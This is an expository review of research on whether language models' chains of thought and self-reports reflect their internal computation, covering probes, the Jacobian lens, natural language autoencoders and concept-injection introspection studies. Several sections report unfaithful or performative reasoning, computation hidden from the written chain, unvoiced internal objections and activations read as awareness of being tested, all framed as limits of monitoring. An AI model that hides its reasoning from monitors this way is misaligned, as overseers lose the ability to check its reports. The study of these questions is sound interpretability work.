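A step can also affect the answer and still misdescribe how the model got the step's result. Suppose a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle by writing, "By Pythagoras, the third side is 13 cm," and adding 5, 12 and 13 to get 30 cm. If we change the 13 to 16 and the model answers 33 cm, the answer depended on the written number. But the model may have produced the 13 by recognising 5, 12 and 13 as a familiar set of sides, without squaring anything. The words "by Pythagoras" would then be false, and editing the number would not reveal that.

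These edits test how the text affects the answer but not how the model's computation produces the text, and Jia and Mu limit their claims accordingly. Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish a *causal* chain, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one. Editing the text can't reveal influences that never appear in it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, searched for such influences in the activations of five models and found that concepts that drive an answer don't always appear in the chain.

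## What do a model's internal activations show about its written steps?

Editing a chain of thought can show that the answer depended on a written 13, but not whether the model squared anything to get it. To find that out, researchers have to interpret the model's activations. They can trace which parts of the model contributed to an answer, train a classifier to detect one piece of information, or translate the activations into words. The best way to check the resulting interpretation is to change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted.

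### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the total. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. The model said it had carried a one, but neither path did so.

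A likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but these rarely describe a way of adding that suits a transformer, so the model had to find one in training. Its explanation is what Nisbett and Wilson would expect from an outside observer who knows how people usually add.

Each number in an activation helps represent many different things, so to trace a computation, the researchers first train a second network, called a replacement model, to imitate the original model using components that people can label. For a single prompt, they then draw an *attribution graph*, which shows which components contributed to which others and to the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes another case from the same research, in which the model had to name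 the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a component for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this component with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The graph alone is only a hypothesis, and strictly it describes the replacement model. The swap is much better evidence because the original model produced "Sacramento" and could have answered something else. But Šekrst and Geld point out that each graph takes a lot of human work and covers one prompt, so nobody can check millions of conversations this way.

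### What a probe can establish

A *probe* is a tool that takes less work to use. To find out whether a model's activations contain the answer to a true-or-false step, a researcher collects many activations, labels each one true or false, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier then labels new activations correctly, they contain the answer in some form, but the model may not have used it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, even though the hand doesn't use that information to move.

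Earlier studies found that probes can do well even on random control tasks, because an activation consists of thousands of numbers, which give a classifier many ways to divide the examples. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, evaluate nested true-or-false expressions with 31 operations. The model got 99.2% right when it wrote out the steps and 59% when it had to answer immediately. They also found that probes could still read the result of a step long after the model had finished using it, so a probe's success is weak evidence of when a computation took place.

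Chun and colleagues therefore added a measure that needs no trained classifier. Let *N*\* be the number of randomly chosen dimensions needed, on average, to separate the activations for "true" from those for "false". The *manifold capacity* is

α = 2 / *N*\*

The capacity, α, is 0.1 if it takes 20 dimensions to separate the two groups and 0.5 if it takes 4. For each operation, the capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, fell, and then rose again, by a little less, when a later operation needed that result. The same pattern appeared in two other open models, although one of them, gpt-oss-20b, got only 78% of the answers right.

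This measure doesn't prove that the model used the information either, but the timing is hard to explain if the written steps were only for show. However, the prompt dictated the format and order of the steps, and a model's text and computation may be less closely aligned when it writes freely.

### Answers the activations give away early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for chains that continue after the answer is already available inside the model. They studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion, on the easier MMLU exam questions and the hardest part of GPQA. All the questions had four options. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

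1. A probe read the activations up to that point.
2. The researchers cut the chain off and made the model choose an option immediately.
3. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and said which option the model had settled on, if any. This reader is the *monitor*.

Ordinary probes, which use one token's activation, did little better than chance. The probes that worked used all the activations so far and learned which to weight most heavily. They are also better suited to a chain of thought in which evidence for the answer may appear at any point.

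On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were often right from the beginning of the chain, long before the monitor could tell which option the model would choose. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose as the chain went on. In this table, a figure near zero means that the accuracy of the two methods rose at the same rate:

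| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call a chain *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe put more than 90% on option B before R1 had written anything, and its confidence stayed the same while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe rose to about 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 pointed out the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe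 changed to another answer.

The evidence that text and activations move together on hard questions is strong for R1, but for GPT-OSS the gap between them on GPQA was still about half as large as on MMLU. How hard a question is for the particular model also seems to matter. Smaller models trained on R1's output, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, had smaller gaps on MMLU than the full R1. The probe for the smallest one did little better than chance at first and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. Truncation tests led to a similar conclusion about larger models and easier questions.

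"Confident" may be too strong a word for what the probe detects. The probe could have learned that a model's first leaning usually survives its deliberation, much as a waiter can often predict a regular customer's order before the customer has decided. The forced answers help somewhat, because they show that the model would have chosen the same option if interrupted, but it may not have settled on that option yet.

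Boppana and colleagues also had the monitor mark the places where a chain backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. If these were an act, they should be as common in chains where the probe was confident throughout as in the rest. In 215 of R1's 522 chains on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. These chains changed course in 2.0% of their steps, compared with 4.5% in the rest. Such moments were therefore less than half as common in the confident chains, which is weaker evidence than the paper's summary suggests when it says they occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in the probe's prediction.

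The written changes of course did not line up step by step with the probe's shifts either. R1 on MMLU tended to write that it was reconsidering after the probe had shifted, whereas GPT-OSS tended to write this before the shift. The pattern also varied with how many steps the researchers looked ahead. A model may sometimes report a change that has already happened and sometimes change its answer because of what it has written.

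If later steps add nothing to the answer, skipping them should not reduce accuracy. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% and saved half of the tokens. The paper's summary gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA. The skipped tokens were mostly unnecessary for reaching the answer, but they could still have accurately explained why it was right or served as a check on it.

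### Computation with no text to read

A model can also do work that its chain of thought leaves out. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with filler tokens, which earlier studies had found useful mainly after special training. They asked recent models for immediate answers to synthetic problems, such as multiplying large numbers, and placed irrelevant tokens before the answer. The tokens were the same for every question, so they gave no information about any particular one. Many models answered more accurately with the tokens than without them, though none had received special training to use them. In another test, extra tokens helped one model satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition while doing its main task just as well.

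Filler text never changes, so a reader can't learn from it what the model is computing. A probe trained on an open model's activations over the filler could recover some information about the right answer, but Baherwani and colleagues caution that the model may not have used it. On one version of the multiplication task, filler still helped when they prevented the filler positions from using information from the question. Those positions can't have been working on the problem in that case, and may have helped only by changing how the model distributed its attention. The experiments show that a model can do better for reasons that don't appear in its text, but they don't show that it can carry out a long argument without writing it down. Written reasoning still helped much more than filler.

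### Words the model is ready to say

A probe can find only what its designer thought to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that instead lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes an activation in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely, either immediately or later in the text, and others less likely. A table of slopes called a Jacobian gives the size of these effects. On a single prompt, the slopes also reflect whatever the model happens to be doing there, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over many positions in a thousand prompts:

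*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying an activation *h* by *J*, and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It assigns each word a direction among the activations, and the *J-space* consists of sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

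The researchers tested whether the model uses these directions by swapping them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. On 50 two-step questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 listed 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers, so the model had gone through the intermediate results without writing them.

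In another experiment, the researchers measured how much a probe may pick up that the model doesn't use. They made probes for the unspoken concepts in 90 questions by averaging activations, and split each probe into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part held only 10% to 15% of the probe's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when they also held the J-space fixed.

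The model can keep this internal content separate from its text. Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 mentally. Partway through "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The researchers also asked the model to choose between two options on questions with no agreed answer, then made it begin its response with the option it had not preferred. In 88% of these cases it went on to argue for that option, much like the people who gave reasons for a photograph they had rejected. But the lens listed "BUT" much more strongly just after that option than just after the preferred one. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as an objection the model didn't voice. That is a lot to infer from one word, although the word appeared far less in the controls.

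They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The model still did well on multiple-choice exam questions and at judging sentiment, but it did much worse at translation, summarising, writing sonnets and reasoning in several steps. Written reasoning was affected less than Anthropic's announcement suggests when it describes the loss of the model's "higher-order cognitive functions". On GSM8K maths problems, removing the J-space did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This is probably because it could read intermediate results back from its written steps instead of holding them internally, which supports the view that a chain of thought serves as working memory.

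The word "workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning once it enters a shared space. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who have long worked on this theory, questioned the team while it was revising the paper and published their own commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, also says the results do not settle the question.

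The lens is a poor check on a written explanation's logic, because it lists words without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a correct inference or a confused one. The lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name, and the researchers can't interpret some of its lists. Some computation doesn't pass through the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, Sonnet 4.5 said that a Spanish passage was in French, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. A concept missing from the list may therefore still have influenced the answer.

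### Using the lens to find unfaithful chains

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the J-lens to look for signs of unfaithfulness in two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They started with questions for which they had one chain labelled faithful and another labelled unfaithful. Their method, VERITAS, works as follows:

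1. Divide each chain into phases from beginning to end, and average the activations in each phase at every layer.
2. Subtract the averages for the unfaithful chain from those for the faithful one, and average the differences over all the questions.
3. Use the J-lens to find the words whose directions best match the differences.
4. Measure how closely the activations of a new chain match those words at each layer and phase, and how the match changes along the way.
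5. Give these measurements to a simple classifier, which decides whether the chain is faithful.

In the faithful chains, the most prominent words concerned the details of the question and, towards the end, checking. In the unfaithful chains, words for explaining and reporting a conclusion soon became the most prominent, roughly as one would expect if the model were defending an answer rather than finding it.

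Wang and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over five sets of questions, VERITAS scored 0.749 on Qwen3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1, while the best rival methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. A language model that judged Qwen3's chains from the text alone averaged 0.575. The activations evidently contain evidence that a reader of the text would miss, but VERITAS is wrong about roughly one chain in four, so it can't establish whether any particular chain is faithful.

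A classifier trained on someone's judgments of which chains are faithful learns to reproduce those judgments, including any mistakes that leave a consistent pattern in the activations. Although the lens measures the causal effects of activations on words, the classifier only finds patterns that correlate with the labels. To show that a chain became unfaithful because the model lost track of the question, researchers would have to restore the information about the question and see whether the chain improved.

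### Translating activations into sentences

Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) in 2026 to translate an activation into a few short descriptive phrases, which can express relations that a list of words can't. According to Šekrst and Geld, an NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a description. The second, the *reconstructor*, predicts the original activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the predicted activation as close to the original as possible.

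They score an NLA by the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gave an error of 10 and the reconstructions gave an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. NLAs for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8, each at a single layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the network.

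The researchers confirmed some findings from the descriptions by other methods. When a model was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description included a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. In another case, a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. According to the description, the model was relying on a stored answer, and an attribution graph supported this explanation.

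Šekrst and Geld object that the score rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not the description explains what the activation does. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a false account of the model's purpose, would not lower the score.

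The same could happen with the sum. Suppose a description said, "the end of 36 + 59, where the model is carrying the one". The numbers might be enough for the reconstructor to recover the right activation, and a reader would get the same false account that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave of itself. An NLA is meant to provide independent evidence, but its verbaliser is also a language model. It learned its task partly from summaries Claude wrote of the text before each activation, so it may fill in reasons from general knowledge, as the observers in the job-applicant study did.

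There is some evidence that true claims help the score. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text, the reconstruction worsened more on average if the claim was true than if it was false. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than deleting a false claim on an unrelated one, as one would expect if the reconstructor relies mainly on the general subject. The results were noisy, the rate of invented details did not fall during training, and all the claims were about the text rather than the model's reasoning. So the objection seems right about the score, although it doesn't show that descriptions of reasoning are usually wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes and treating the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means.

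Šekrst and Geld reply that nobody has an independent record of hidden goals or strategic deception in a released model to check against. They propose a test that doesn't need one. The test is to change the clause about the activation's purpose, reconstruct the activation, and use the difference to steer the model, as in the couplet. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the clause. If it changes, the model's behaviour under steering can be evidence for or against the clause.

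Such a test can show that an activation affects what the model does without showing that the description labels it correctly. For example, NLAs describe some activations as the model's belief that researchers are testing it. Steering those activations changes the model's measured awareness of being tested as expected, and so does making the prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the results would be the same if the activations represented only that the prompt looked artificial.

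## Can a model report its own internal states when asked?

Chatbots readily answer questions about what they are thinking, and asking them is simpler than examining them from outside with probes, lenses and autoencoders. But a model can give a convincing answer without drawing on its internal state at all, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done when it said it had carried the one in an addition problem.

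To tell a genuine self-report from one that only sounds convincing, researchers need to know what state the model was in. Jack Lindsey knew part of that state because he set it himself. Anthropic announced his results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the full account.

### Four criteria

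Lindsey counts a model's description of its state as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A description that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because training taught it to |
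| Internality | The state affects the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written | A model reads its own strange replies and concludes that someone has tampered with it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers internally that it is in the state before it says so | Researchers push a model to say "love", and it happens to have begun its sentence with "I am thinking about" |

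The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey admits he has only indirect evidence for it. He asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, rather than what it is thinking about. A tendency to say "love" would be enough to produce the word "love", but the model needs some further step to get from that tendency to the answer "yes".

### Putting a thought into a model

Lindsey's method is *concept injection*. With "bread" as the concept, it works as follows:

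1. Record the activations in one layer just before the model answers "Tell me about bread."
2. Subtract the average activations for many other words. The remaining list of numbers, *v*, represents what is particular to bread.
3. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it and will do so on some trials.
4. While the model reads the question and replies, change the activations *h* in that layer to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
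5. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On control trials, skip step 4.

The model reads the same words whether or not the researchers inject a concept, so it can't get the answer from the text. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Another language model judged the replies.

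With 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and none of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. The 20% rate comes from the layer and injection strength that worked best. In some failed trials, the concept affected the reply but the model didn't report it. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

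Injecting a vector might simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the injections didn't make it say yes more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about it. But when Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded 18% of the time. When he didn't tell the model about the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies looked like introspection.

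Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the swapped photographs. He put a word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. If he added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model more often claimed the word as its own and gave a reason for having said it. Adding the vector after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, as introspection requires, although the reason it gave was made up.

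### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither reported one in the control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

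"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses about the injected concept and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. A model with partial access to the concept should make related mistakes, such as "sea" for "ocean". Qwen's wrong guesses instead reflect its default output, since it also produces "apple" when simply asked to name a word. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly filled gaps in their self-knowledge with reasons that seemed likely.

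The correct names may not come from introspection either. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while the correct ones came later, after about 43 words on average for injections at one layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen still reported an injection about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at later layers. They conclude that the model detects that something is odd, and the continuing injection then pushes it towards naming the concept. If so, the model's "yes" could meet Lindsey's fourth criterion even though the name it gives does not.

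Other controls show that some of the yes answers are weak evidence that the model detected an injection. With an injection at one of the better layers, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to either of these questions, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had.

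In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a vector for one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier exchange, and removed it before asking anything. The model then had to pick the concept from a numbered list. The researchers read its choices from a layer near the end, where they carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). The model picked "death" correctly 89% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave lasting effects that the model doesn't recognise as such. In the same way, a person with a tune in their head may pick its title from a list without noticing that they had been humming it.

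The prompt strongly affected the model's answers. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked plainly whether they had injected a concept into the model's activations, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they first showed the model a document about how it might access its earlier activations, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Even with the plain question, a signal of the injection was visible in late layers before fading in the last two or three, so a model that says no may still have the information. The same document lowered accuracy in the larger Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, so the same prompt does not bring out the ability in every model.

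### What makes the model say yes

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, investigated why Gemma 3 27B answers "yes" after an injection. They found that the model answers "no" by default. Components in its later layers, which they call *gates*, are active in ordinary runs and push towards "no". An injection activates some of a very large number of earlier components, the *evidence carriers*, which suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on the same gates.

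To test this, the researchers returned the gates to their normal values during an injection, which cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gate values from an injected run into a normal one made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time when there was none. Naming the concept relied mostly on later layers. This would explain Lederman and Mahowald's results, because a gate that responds the same way to bread and to justice can signal that something has changed but not what.

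The ability appears during the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials, which contained no thought to detect, about as often as in trials that did contain one. A second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart after training on examples of good answers, but it could after *preference training*, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

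Later training may also hide the ability by teaching models to deny having inner states. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms. Lindsey co-wrote their paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, so it isn't an independent check on his work.

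Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found similar results with a different method. They labeled ten tokens in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model for the altered token's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't learn anything from its own reply, and they didn't need a language model as judge.

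| Model | Right position after an injection (chance is 10%) | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages overstate how well the models do, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials. Llama also reported a position in 37% of the trials without an injection.

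In each model, 32 attention heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the total, affected whether the model reported any position. One or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. The researchers then combined the outputs of the middle-layer heads from a run with an injection at one token with those of the later heads from a run with an injection at another. The model usually reported the position from the later heads' run. But when the researchers reset the middle-layer heads, the model tended to say "none" even when the later heads carried the location.

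### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Researchers can also look for self-knowledge without altering activations, by comparing a model's reports about itself with an observer's. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the reply. Each model predicted its own answers better than a different model trained on the same facts about it. Nisbett and Wilson made the same comparison between human participants and observers, but found no such advantage for the participants.

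Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model's advantage in predicting its own behavior could come from similarity. A woman can predict which film she will choose better than a stranger can, but her twin sister might do just as well. To show that the woman has privileged access, a researcher would have to show that she predicts her choice better than her twin does.

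Song and colleagues ran this test on 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers they started training with. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways:

Direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Meta = log P(answer "1") − log P(answer "2"), when asked which sentence is better English

Researchers can measure a model's preference between two sentences directly, by which one it is more likely to write, or by asking it. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own direct preferences more closely than those of a nearly identical model. On 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed, a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than those of nearly identical models. They were reliably worse at matching only the preferences of unrelated models. A test on predicting the next word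 gave the same result.

The models usually chose the grammatical sentence by either measure, but the two measures agreed only weakly on individual pairs. The models' answers therefore seem to come from real knowledge of grammar that is partly separate from the knowledge they use in writing.

These results don't contradict Binder's as directly as they seem to. Binder's models had been trained to predict themselves, and Song's hadn't. A model can also predict the second character of its reply by working out the reply and reading off the character, much as people say what they would do by imagining the situation. This gives the model an advantage over an outsider without requiring any knowledge of how it produces the reply. Lindsey likewise thinks that models predict themselves better than others do because each has its own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show awareness of their processing.

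A forum post from August 2026 argues that research on model introspection has neglected outside observers, and its author found none in the experiments discussed on that forum. The post proposes that a model with a memory lasting across conversations should predict its own later choices, while observers predict them from its past transcripts. Privileged access would be measured by how much better the model predicts than the observers do. Nobody had run the test. The author discloses a stake in it, as co-author of a published plan for such tests, and says that an AI system with this kind of memory searched the literature and drafted the post.

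It is right to compare models with outside observers, as Binder and Song both did. Concept injection needs an observer less than other methods do. The prompt is identical with and without an injection, so until the model starts to reply, someone who sees only the text can only guess whether there was one. Observers matter more when a model explains its choices, as they did with Nisbett and Wilson's participants.

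### Introspection or a sense that something is odd

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on something that an observer can't get from the input, and it must come from *second-order* computation, meaning that one of the model's states represents a fact about another, such as "that answer was a guess". A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size might always be right, but it would fail the second condition because nothing in it would represent its own states.

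Singh and colleagues applied the observer condition to a study by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's own activations, showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which seemed to show that it had access to its activations. But a simple classifier given only the model's initial numbers for the input words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups so that they had no connection with the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. This convincingly refutes the apparent evidence of access, since the original task didn't require it.

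Concept injection meets that condition, but in Lindsey's design "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often classed these trials as injections too. When the models could also answer that the prompt had interfered with them, neither could reliably tell this interference from an injection. Llama mostly chose "injection", and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

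This shows that the model can't support the full claim "I detect an injected thought." It is weaker evidence that the model isn't reporting its state, because an obsessive prompt also changes its activations. A person can report a racing heart without knowing what caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their causes. They add that distinguishing the two kinds of interference wouldn't prove second-order computation. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

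Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Their models also singled out one of ten tokens, which takes more than a general sense that something is wrong. But the threshold program could do that too, by checking each token in turn. The gates that Macar and colleagues found are the best candidate for a second-order state, because they turn many kinds of disturbance into one signal, but they are also what we would expect if the model had learned something like the threshold rule. How much the disagreement matters depends on whether introspection requires only a reliable internal route from a state to a report, which some models have for injections, or also requires the model to represent the state as its own, which no experiment has yet shown.

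### Information that doesn't reach the report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such route in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He gave them ordinary benchmark questions, altered one part of the computation on some runs, and asked whether anything had changed. He scored the answers by taking one altered run and one unaltered run and asking how often the model gave a higher "changed" score to the altered one:

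AUROC = P(altered score > unaltered score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

Guessing gives 0.5, as does always saying yes, and perfect detection gives 1. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007.

The design includes two further controls. One makes random changes that disrupt the computation as much as the main intervention does, to test whether a model notices only general damage. The other shows a copy of the model only the visible output, to measure how much an outside reader could infer from it. Ferrara acknowledges that he fully matched the damage in only one of the eight models, and that his observer scores come from the weakest type of observer he defines. Neither problem undermines the main result, because both controls test for other explanations of success, and none of these models succeeded.

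The failure was in reporting the changes. In two of the models not trained to report them, a probe detected the change from the activations 95.8% and 75.0% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident in it after a change, and its confidence alone scored 0.647. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes detected all 100 altered runs and raised no false alarms in 100 unaltered ones.

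Ferrara's conclusion that current open models can't introspect on changes like these is too broad, because Lederman and Mahowald's much larger open models detected injections. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Zou's models were no larger than Ferrara's. The wording of the question and the kind of change probably matter too, as they did for Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues traced how the gap between what a model's activations contain and what the model reports changes during training. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, added a vector to the activations for one of them, and asked the model to identify that sentence. They also trained a probe on 288 examples to identify the sentence from the activations.

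| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer (chance is 11.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was right 37.2% of the time even before training, when the model's parameters were still random. The network's architecture alone causes a strong injection to leave a trace that spreads to later tokens. During training, the model learned to turn that trace into an answer, which doesn't require a general ability to inspect its own computation. The result also depended heavily on where the researchers added the vector. When they added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

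Rubin's base model had to choose one of nine sentences and couldn't answer "none", so it could compare the sentences with one another without deciding how much disturbance counts as a change. This may explain why it succeeded even though Macar and colleagues found that base models can't tell whether an injection has happened.

### Noticing a change and explaining an answer

In all the injection experiments, researchers add something foreign to a model's activations, and the correct report is a single word or number. To explain how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have had to report two parallel paths, neither of which contained anything foreign. The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found responds to disturbances, so there is no reason to expect it to respond to an ordinary sum. Similarly, a person may notice at once that they have lost their train of thought but be unable to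 say how they had been reasoning.

Singh and colleagues describe the work that comes closest to testing explanations, by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues. Plunkett's team trained models to make choices by weighing several features, using randomly generated weights, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Suppose a model had learned to give twice as much weight to a flat's ceiling height as to its rent. An observer who knows what people usually want in a flat would not guess this, so the model's accurate report would pass the test that Nisbett and Bellows's participants failed when they explained why they liked a job applicant.

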